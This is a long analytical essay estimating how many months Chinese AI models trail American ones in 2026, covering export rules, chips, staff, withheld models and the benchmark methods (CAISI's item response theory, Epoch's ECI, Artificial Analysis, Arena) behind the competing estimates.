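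Testers can't remove this limit as they could an outer safety filter, because a model trained without the data lacks some of the skills. They could train the downloaded weights on hacking tasks and measure how much ability returns, which would also help estimate what criminals could do with the weights. But the result would depend on the testers' data and skill. The cleanest solution would be for Moonshot to let outsiders test the unrestricted version.

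The right version to test depends on the question. Assessing the danger from public models should involve testing the one attackers can download, including after further training. Assessing Moonshot as a laboratory needs the 90.5% version. A comparison of general ability could leave out cyber tests or report them separately. CAISI's overall estimate for DeepSeek V4 included cybersecurity, and an estimate weighted the same way would count K3.1 Pro's limits as a lack of general capability.

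### Internal, state and military models

The unrestricted version of K3.1 Pro is documented evidence that Moonshot had a model better at one skill than any it had published. Moonshot also privately used an early version of K3 to write kernels for its own engineers. Both models were closely related to ones that Moonshot released soon afterwards, so they are weak evidence for a hidden generation of much stronger models.

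No Chinese state or military model more capable than the commercial ones has been publicly documented. Such a model may exist, but claims about it are conjecture. The nearest thing to official evidence is a passage in China's draft export rules of October 2026 that covers AI agents designed for national defence and for critical information infrastructure (summarised in Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). This suggests that officials expect such agents to be worth protecting. It doesn't show that they run on a secret model, since an agency could build such an agent by giving a commercial model private data and special tools.

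The shortage of chips also makes a much larger secret model less likely. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the most heavily trained Chinese models used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. A state project that used five times as much would need large numbers of the processors that China's best laboratories are struggling to get. The state could in principle reserve chips for itself, so the shortage does not rule out such a project. It is also weak evidence against smaller models trained for a narrow military task.

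### Beijing's limits on publishing weights

In July 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report citing three unnamed people. The discussions covered both closed and open models. Transpacifica's analysis of the report suggested two signs of a change in policy: a closed flagship from a laboratory that used to publish its best model, and an open-weight model with limits the government had required.

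By November there were cases resembling both, in Qwen4-Max and K3.1 Pro. Neither proves that officials intervened. Alibaba had commercial reasons to keep its flagship's weights closed, and Moonshot presented its cyber limits as its own choice. But Moonshot announced those limits a week after the government proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware, so it may have been anticipating the rules.

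The proposal came on 16 October, when the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of technologies subject to export control, 23 of them related to AI. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or efficiency.

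ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October. Four, including Kimi K3, had crossed the second. The third is the hardest to predict, because the draft doesn't specify which rankings count, and a model could qualify through one narrow skill.

The rules would not cover weights that are already public, or foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and programming interfaces. The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* quotes the consultant Alfredo Montufar-Helu, who thinks the leadership prefers to keep the technology at home and sell access abroad. The public could comment until 15 November, and one unnamed source expected the government to adopt the rules by the end of the year.

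In the meantime, companies must register certain exports in advance. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the process within a week, including the steps for publishing weights. MiniMax's registration also covers some models it had not yet launched, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). The Standard's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* reports that the commerce ministry has promised simpler licensing for open-source exports.

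So far the policy has not stopped large open releases. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 5 November, almost three weeks after the draft appeared, although the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the proposed size limit. This is good evidence that the models released in 2026 were not simply the ones censors allowed through. It is weaker evidence about 2027, when final rules may apply.

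If the government adopts the draft and refuses many licences, open-weight models will become a worse sample of Chinese AI. The top-ten condition would cover the strongest models, so outsiders would be less likely to get the weights of better models. Laboratories might also keep open models just below two trillion parameters and sell bigger ones as a service. One person told Reuters that, in the worst case, developers might have to maintain separate domestic and overseas versions of the same downloadable model. Foreign testers would then measure the overseas version.

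### Correcting for holding time

Even if every Chinese laboratory published its best model, release dates would give a distorted picture of the race between laboratories, because companies keep finished models to themselves for different lengths of time. The correction is simple:

lag at completion = lag at release + months the American model was held − months the Chinese model was held

The gap between two models' release dates can differ from the gap between when they were finished, because companies hold finished models for different lengths of time. Suppose a Chinese model comes out five months after an equally capable American one, which the American company had held for two months. If the Chinese company had held its model for half a month, it finished 6.5 months after the American company (5 + 2 − 0.5). If it had held the model for four months, it finished only three months after (5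 + 2 − 4).

The best-documented American case is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Employees could use it from 24 February 2026, six weeks before Anthropic announced it on 7 April, though scaling01 cautions that the February version may not have been identical to the one announced. The announcement was not a general release, and the public had no comparable model until Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Fable 5 was probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, according to scaling01. Anthropic therefore had this level of ability three and a half months before ordinary customers did.

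Suppose the Chinese model trails by five months at release and was held for half a month after it was finished. If the American model was held for six weeks, the lag at completion is about 5.9 months. If it was held for three and a half months, the lag is eight months. The choice of what counts as a release therefore affects the estimate more than exactly when Moonshot finished its model.

But neither figure is an estimate for Kimi K3. The formula uses the holding time of the American model that the Chinese one matches, and K3 was far from Mythos Preview on the index that scaling01 used. Its closest matches were OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Scaling01 did not know when either became available internally, so applying Anthropic's six weeks to them would be a guess.

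Chinese holding times are even harder to establish. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after launching the model, so it held the weights for at least that long, plus however long it had the finished model before launch. A hold of several months would hurt Moonshot commercially, because it usually releases a major model every six months and competes with domestic rivals that publish theirs. scaling01 also thinks that American laboratories test for safety much more thoroughly, which could add about a month to American holding times.

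The correction therefore probably makes the Chinese lag longer. scaling01 went further in July and suggested that K3 looked close to the frontier because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models, including Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Both companies had released models with those names by October, when Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with them. The releases fit his suggestion but don't show that the models were finished in July.

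### Chips, copies and the next model

A model's weights show what one copy can do, but a country's capability also depends on how many copies it can run. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If both countries had identical models, the United States could run roughly 16 times as many copies at the same speed, and use them to serve more customers or do more research.

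The difference between individual chips is also large. Stored at four bits per parameter, K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes. By the specifications Tom's Hardware gives, holding the model would take ten of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT processors or five of Nvidia's Rubin processors. How fast a model writes often depends on how fast the chips can read its parameters from memory. The ten Huawei chips could together read about 40 terabytes a second and the five Nvidia chips about 100, so half as many Nvidia chips could produce text about two and a half times as fast. This comparison is rough, because real systems also need memory for users' conversations and lose some speed when chips communicate.

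China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, if it could manufacture enough. Some evidence suggests that domestic chips can support serious training. Gul reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and that the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter by the end of June. Popularity on OpenRouter depends on price as well as ability, so this doesn't show that LongCat was close to the frontier.

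Weights also can't show how quickly a laboratory can train its next model. The American rule of 19 November on renting chips abroad had no effect on K3.1 Pro's performance, but it may have changed Moonshot's prospects considerably. People familiar with the company told Reuters that losing all access to overseas computing could extend the usual six months between its major releases to 12 months or longer, according to The Business Times.

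According to the same report, Z.ai had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of the year, but the rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The forecasts come from unnamed people, and companies affected by a rule have reason to exaggerate the harm when they hope to soften it. Signs from the chip market partly support the forecasts. After the rule, data centres elsewhere in Asia had spare capacity and were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly price of renting an advanced Nvidia B300 processor fell by 7% between the end of October and late November.

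A benchmark score can therefore stay accurate but become a poor guide to the future. If Moonshot's next major model takes a year instead of six months, its released model will look steadily worse against new American ones even if the company's researchers are as good as before.

### Staff and training data

Chinese laboratories also have fewer people. Qian reports that DeepSeek had about one twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. She adds that the shortage of computing power makes Chinese laboratories less attractive to researchers, who have less freedom there to try new ideas.

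DeepSeek's models are more impressive because the company got close to the frontier with far fewer people. But a small staff also limits how many experiments, products and safety tests a laboratory can manage at once, which would matter more as AI companies take on more kinds of work. The flow of talent may not always favour America, either. The Next Web (2026), summarising Stanford HAI's report, says that migration of AI specialists to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017. This is compatible with Qian's evidence, which concerns researchers who were already there, most of whom stayed.

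Qian's argument about data depends on the shift from pretraining to post-training. Laboratories everywhere pretrain on much the same internet text, only about 1.1% of which is in Chinese, so China's large population gives it little advantage at this stage. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training took up about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024, and projects that it will take up 55% by late 2026, while pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%. Post-training needs specialised tasks and expert examples, and Qian thinks the Chinese industry that supplies them is at a very early stage.

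K3.1 Pro is a partial counterexample. Moonshot AI says in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that it made the model by giving K3 much more post-training, with practice tasks from hundreds of fields. The model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index at release, 11 points more than K3, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot evidently had enough suitable data for a large improvement within about three months. The source of the data is less clear, given Anthropic's claim that Moonshot collected millions of Claude's answers that summer.

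### Many laboratories and many users

Gul's argument about depth is based on dozens of Chinese companies, including phone makers, internet companies and a start-up that came out of a hedge fund. If one or two fail, China still has the others. Different companies may also lead in different fields, as ByteDance has with its video generator Seedance.

A reasonable statistical argument supports this. If each of ten laboratories had a 10% chance of an important advance in a given year, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Open releases increase the advantage of having many laboratories, because the other nine can study and build on the successful model.

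The companies' chances are not independent, however, because all of them face the same export controls and several are accused of learning from the same American models. One new restriction can therefore slow many of them at once. Dividing a limited supply of chips among dozens of companies also makes it harder for any one to attempt a very large training run. Depth is therefore better evidence that China will remain a few months behind than that it will overtake America. Depth would matter more if frontier progress came to depend more on clever methods and less on the size of the largest run.

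National capability also includes how many people use a country's models, which test scores leave out and open-weight models distort. Chinese models accounted for about 41% of Hugging Face downloads over a year, according to *别再问追没追上* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. But China's most popular chat app is ByteDance's Doubao, with 155 million weekly users, compared with 81.6 million for DeepSeek's app. Since ByteDance keeps its best models closed, download counts miss much of the AI use inside China. Worldwide, ChatGPT remains the largest consumer product by a wide margin.

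Download counts can also understate foreign use, because other developers build new models on Chinese weights. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives the example of Rakuten AI 3.0, which Rakuten launched in March as Japan's largest model. Its configuration files showed that the company had built it on DeepSeek V3. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. A company that uses either model may never download anything from China or appear in a Chinese developer's user figures.

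## How test scores become an estimate in months

Published estimates of how far Chinese AI trailed American AI in 2026 range from under two months to about nine. Many of them compare different models or count the months differently, so they are not all directly comparable.

| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01, using the Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 with the American frontier | 1.2 to 1.6 |
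| Epoch AI | open-weight with closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| scaling01, using an Epoch-style score | Kimi K3 with the American frontier | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 with the American frontier | 6 |
| Epoch AI | China with the United States, average from 2023 to 2025 | 7 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 with the American frontier | 8 |
| scaling01, looking forward | Chinese laboratories with Claude Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 8.8 |

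All but the last are backward-looking lags, which measure how long ago the frontier reached the trailing model's current level. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the trailing side will take to reach a level the frontier has already reached.

### From answers to ability

CAISI's estimate starts with item response theory, a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from who solved what. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, then:

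chance of success = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance with an easier task. CAISI looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

It then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure). GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, or by about 14 if "triple" is rounded from 3.16, as on the usual Elo scale. Either way, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

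No benchmark in CAISI's results shows a ratio that large, though the ratio can't be calculated for OTIS-AIME 2025, where GPT-5.5 scored 100%. V4 solved 32% of the hacking challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 71%, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about five times V4's, and most of the other ratios are smaller. The model may still fit well, because mixing easy and hard tasks in a benchmark shrinks the ratio. Suppose a test has three tasks, with difficulties of 200, 800 and 1600. V4 would average 49% and GPT-5.5 69%, so GPT-5.5's odds would be only about double V4's. Both models nearly always solve the first task and usually fail the third, which hides most of the difference between them.

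The simple version of this method that CAISI uses gives no extra credit for hard questions. If two models take the same tasks, the one with the higher weighted number of correct answers gets the higher ability estimate, regardless of which tasks it got right. The method is useful for comparing models that took different tests and for stretching out differences near the top of the scale, where going from 96% to 99% correct roughly quadruples the odds of a correct answer.

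### From ability to months

CAISI found that V4's ability was similar to that of GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and DeepSeek released V4 about eight and a half months later, on 24 April 2026. CAISI also fitted trend lines to the best American and Chinese models, and the American line leads by roughly eight months.

The stated margin of error for V4 is 28 points in either direction. The American frontier rose about 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or roughly 54 a month, so 28 points equal only about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests matters more. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, and two of them, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, had only one test each in V4's results. Those two tests made up two fifths of the weight, and V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points on both. If CAISI published the lag under several other weightings, readers could see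 how much the lag depends on the weighting.

### Epoch AI's index as a check

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also uses item response theory, but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability. A benchmark with a steeper slope separates similar models better, so it counts for more. Epoch AI appears to fix the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so its points can't be compared with CAISI's.

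By 1 September 2026, Epoch AI had published scores for most major models, so lags for several Chinese releases can be calculated in the same way. For each one, this table gives the American record-holders that scored just below and just above it, and the time from each of their releases to its own.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Nearest American record-holders | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
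| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini, o1 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 | 6.7 to 7.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 to 6.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | o3-pro, GPT-5 | 8.5 to 10.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 to 6.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 to 8.3 |
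| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |

Epoch AI estimates a longer lag than CAISI for both models that the two organisations scored. It puts V4 at 8.5 to 10.4 months behind, compared with CAISI's eight, and GLM-5.2 at about seven to eight, compared with CAISI's six. The comparison doesn't support the suspicion that CAISI, a government agency, exaggerated the lag.

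CAISI's choice of model did affect the estimate, however. V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated, but Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index. The two models' error ranges overlap, so V4 may have been the better one. Still, anyone who took K2.6 as China's best model in April would have estimated that China was five to six months behind instead of eight or more.

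#### How the counting rule changes the answer

Models come out weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model's score seldom matches an American model's exactly. To estimate the gap in months, an analyst can count from the release of the American model that scored just above or just below the Chinese one, or draw a trend line through each country's scores and measure the time between the lines.

Under its own rule for comparing the countries, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model on each day and finds the last date when the leading American model was no more than one ECI point better. By this rule, the September scores put V4 at 6.5 months behind when it was released, because GPT-5 Pro had raised the record to just over one point above V4's score in October 2025. If V4 had scored a tenth of a point more, the lag would have been counted from Gemini 3 Pro in November and come to 5.2 months.

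A tenth of a point is far smaller than the error in the scores. Averaging over many days, as Epoch AI does, smooths out some of these jumps. An estimate for a single model is much more sensitive to them, and a difference of two or three months between two such estimates may come entirely from the rule.

### Open against closed, and China against the United States

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four to 14 months and was widest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. Epoch AI also reports that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. News reports sometimes present this four-month figure as the gap between Chinese and American models.

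The two comparisons were once very different. In July 2024 the best open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American model that scored 129.0 on the index, while the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, scored 125.3. This helps explain why Epoch AI's earlier study found open models only three months behind on average between January 2023 and October 2025, when China was about seven months behind.

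By 2026 nearly all the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so the China–US and open–closed comparisons mostly involve the same models. Their results can still differ if a Chinese company keeps its best model closed, since that model counts only as Chinese, or if an American company releases a good open-weight model, which counts only as open.

The remaining difference between four months and seven comes largely from the matching rule. In the study of open models, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of those recalculations, even if it was probably still worse. When Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag rose from four months to six.

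The gap in points suggests a similar figure. Open models were eight points behind on average, and the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points correspond to nearly seven months of progress.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder on the public ones, and the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

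Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, got a similar result from different data. It used measurements by METR, an American research organisation that estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla put open models 4.4 months behind closed ones in September. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, but Mozilla's figure is no more favourable to open models than Epoch AI's.

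### An index with weights chosen by hand

The testing firm Artificial Analysis builds its index more simply, as a weighted average of test scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) listed these weights for version 4.1, which it used in the summer of 2026:

| Test | Main subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | office and professional work | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | programming with a command line | 16% |
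| τ³-Bench Banking | customer service with tools | 14% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | very hard expert questions | 12% |
| AA-Omniscience | factual accuracy (8%) and not inventing facts (4%) | 12% |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 8% |
| GPQA, AA-LCR and CritPt | science, long documents and physics | 6% each |

The first three tests and SciCode make up 58% of the index, as scaling01 points out, so it favours models that are good at agentic work and fairly short programming tasks. A Chinese model that led by five points on those tests and trailed by five on all the others would be 0.8 points ahead overall. If the two groups swapped weights, the same results would put it 0.8 points behind.

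scaling01 thinks the index is a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general capability. He prefers the ECI, partly because nobody sets its weights by hand. That is a fair reason, but the ECI isn't free of human choices either. Its scores depend on which benchmarks people have built and run, and many of those are public tests that developers can train towards. CAISI's method also includes a choice of weights, since it decided that five subjects should count equally.

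### What a percentage gap means

Some estimates give the gap as a percentage instead of in months. The best known is the 2.7% in Stanford HAI's *AI Index*, which China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites as evidence that China is catching up. The percentage comes from Arena ratings of 1,503 and 1,464, but the ratio of two Arena ratings is meaningless because the scale's zero is arbitrary.

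The Elo formula turns the difference of 39 points into the chance that a voter prefers the American model:

1/(1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 56%

This is the same kind of curve that CAISI uses, with a second model in place of the task. But Arena's 39 points and CAISI's 460 measure different things, since voters may split almost evenly between two models even if one solves far more hard problems.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the Bloomberg news company, calculates a percentage gap from LiveBench scores. A percentage makes more sense on this test because a score of zero means a model got nothing right. The gap averaged 10% to 15% over the previous year and fell to 6% in June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was 3%.

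This percentage would be larger if it compared the points each model missed. In October, the best Chinese model scored 81.1 and the best American one 83.4, so the Chinese model fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score, about 14% more than the American model's 16.6. Neither percentage can be converted into a lag in months without a record of when American models scored 81.1.

### Kimi K3, from 1.5 months to nearly nine

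scaling01 made several estimates for K3 within days of its launch, and they show how far method alone can move the answer.

To estimate K3's lag, scaling01 began with the Artificial Analysis index, which in mid-July placed K3 within three points of the leader, Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). K3 scored between Fable 5, released 37 days (1.2 months) before K3, and Opus 4.8, released 49 days (1.6 months) before it. He interpolated between those two ages and put K3 about 1.5 months behind. His trend lines gave 2.9 months.

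The lower estimate depends partly on when the models happened to be released. If Moonshot had launched K3 two weeks after Fable 5, that estimate would have been half a month, even though K3 would have been no better.

For the second estimate, he calculated a preliminary ECI score from the benchmark results available at the time. K3 scored 155.5, just above GPT-5.3-Codex and below GPT-5.4 Pro, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. His trend lines gave a lag of 6.1 months.

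Epoch AI's later score for K3 confirms the range. By September the score had risen nearly two points to 157.3, but K3 was still between the same two American models because their scores had also risen as more results came in. K3 is now about halfway between them instead of close to the lower one, so the central estimate falls from 5.3 months to about 4.9.

The uncertainty is wider than that range. Epoch AI's 90% interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the American scores were exact, K3 would be a little over seven months behind at the lower end of the interval and a little under four at the upper end.

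The estimates of 1.5 and five months really do disagree, because both concern the same model on the same day and count months the same way. K3 was almost level with the best American models on the mix of work that Artificial Analysis tests, but clearly behind on a broader set that includes hard mathematics. The 1.5-month estimate is therefore the one to use for judging what K3 can do for an office, and the five-month estimate for judging what Moonshot could do in research.

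#### Looking forward

scaling01's longest estimates concern Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which he placed at 161 on the ECI by converting Anthropic's own version of the score. If past trends continued, Moonshot would reach that level on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai on 31 December. Those dates are 8.6 and 8.8 months after Anthropic announced the model on 7 April. A trend line for China as a whole gave 11 months.

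These figures don't contradict the five-month estimate for K3. More than three of the 8.6 months had already passed when K3 launched, so the forecast was that Moonshot would need another 5.3 months. Counting instead from the public release of the comparable Fable 5 on 9 June shortens the 8.6-month forecast to about 6.5 months.

If both sides improved at the same constant rate, the forward and backward lags would be equal. The forward lag is longer here because Mythos Preview was a large jump and the Chinese trend was rising a little more slowly. The forward lag is also much less certain. For Z.ai, scaling01's 90% range was 6.6 to 12.5 months, and even that range assumes that the trend holds and that 161 is the right target, although his own range for Mythos Preview was 158 to 166.

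#### Forecasts about losing American help

Some of the longer gaps reported in the news are estimates for hypothetical situations. The nine months in the title of the Tom's Hardware article, for example, assumes that limits on distillation slow Chinese laboratories further. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work at all. Besides distillation, the second figure covers the benefits of published ideas, efficiency methods that American laboratories have already proved, and training materials that are cheaper to buy later.

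At the other extreme, Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the gap had shrunk to two or three months, about one generation of models. The article doesn't explain how he reached that figure. His estimate is close to the one from scaling01's trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index and well below every estimate based on item response theory.

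### Whether the gap is widening

CAISI's chart in May showed the American and Chinese trend lines moving apart. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared it with an Artificial Analysis chart showing a roughly constant gap, and noted that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

Part of the disagreement is about what "gap" means. The gap in ability points between Chinese models and the frontier can grow while the lag in months stays the same, if the frontier speeds up. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rose by six points a year before reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by 14 a year afterwards. With a constant lag of seven months, the gap would have grown from 3.5 points to 8.2.

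The Artificial Analysis index can also hide a widening gap, because scores can't go above 100, which leaves the top models less room to improve theirs.

The gap in months, as estimated from Epoch AI's scores, has varied. DeepSeek-R1 was at most about four months behind when it was released in January 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking was around seven months behind that November, and the leading Chinese releases from April to July 2026 were 4.5 to 6.5 months behind. The gap therefore widened during 2025 and probably narrowed a little in the first half of 2026. CAISI's evaluation came in the middle of that period and relied on V4, which was further behind than some of its Chinese competitors.

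These lags are all measured at release, which makes the trailing side look closer than it is on average. A fairer trend would average the lag over every day, including the months when China had nothing new.

### The figures by December 2026

On the Artificial Analysis index, the gap between Chinese and US models looked small in the summer and large by the end of the year. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in August GLM-5.3 and K3 both had 60 points, against 63 for Claude Opus 5. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model.

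The fall from 60 to 47 doesn't mean that Chinese models got worse. K3.1 Pro scored 55 when Moonshot launched it in late October, and its weights are public and fixed, so its eight-point drop in a month came from the new tests and scoring. The index's top score had dropped earlier too, from 73 to 50, when Artificial Analysis replaced three easier tests in version 4.0, according to The Decoder.

The 18-point gap in November is a fair comparison because both models took the same version of the test. The August gap of three points came from a different version, so the two gaps can't be compared directly. Part of the increase is probably real, since American companies released several strong models that autumn. Converting the 18 points into months would require scoring older American models on the new version and finding when one first reached 47.

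The change of method also undermines forecasts based on the old index. In July, scaling01's trend lines for that index showed Moonshot overtaking Anthropic in February 2027, though he warned against using the index to judge general capability. By late November, it looked very unlikely that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic by that date.

A rough extrapolation of the American trend in Epoch AI's September data puts the frontier at a score of about 169 in early December. K3, at 157, would then be nearly ten months behind the trend line, and a new Chinese model would need to score about 163 to keep the lag at five months. K3.1 Pro came out after those data, so they can't show how close it came to 163.

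Tom's Hardware says GLM-5.3 lags by six to seven months and attributes that estimate to Epoch AI. The estimate matches the figure from Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, so it probably describes hacking skill and shouldn't be treated as an overall lag.

### One number for uneven skills

The estimates based on item response theory all assume that a single number can describe a model's ability, so a model with a higher number should have a better chance of success on every task. DeepSeek V4's results contradict this. CAISI put it 199 points below Opus 4.6, which means its odds of success should have been about a third of Opus 4.6's on every task, yet it scored higher on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience.

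One could estimate a separate lag for V4 in each subject. Opus 4.6 was 11 weeks older than V4, so V4 was less than three months behind in school mathematics, if it was behind at all. In hacking and abstract puzzles, where Opus 4.6 was well ahead, V4 was more than three months behind. The overall estimate of eight months combines all five subjects and does not describe V4's position in any of them particularly well. Even within cybersecurity, UK AISI found a longer lag on whole networks than on short tasks.

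There is still a good case for the single number, because models that are better at one kind of task are usually better at others. CAISI says it chose the simple version of the method partly because it predicts results well. scaling01 gives an example from Anthropic's version of the index, which predicted that Claude 3 Opus would score slightly below 50% on GPQA-Diamond, where it scored 50.4%. Errors that small hardly matter for following the frontier over several years.

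Errors matter more when they run in the same direction. If Chinese models regularly do better than their overall ability predicts on public exams, and worse on private or very long tasks, then an index with many public exams will show a smaller gap than an index with few. Developers can also aim at the tests in a popular index. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says companies commonly buy training data for benchmarks on which they are behind. It considers GLM-5.3's published scores genuine but judges the model to be probably narrower than Claude Fable or GPT Sol.

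Researchers could test the assumption that one ability score per model is enough. They could estimate two scores, for example one for exam questions and one for long agentic tasks, and check whether these predict results on tasks left out of the estimate better than a single score does. If the second score helped mainly with Chinese models, a single lag for China would be misleading, and it would be better to publish a lag for each kind of work.
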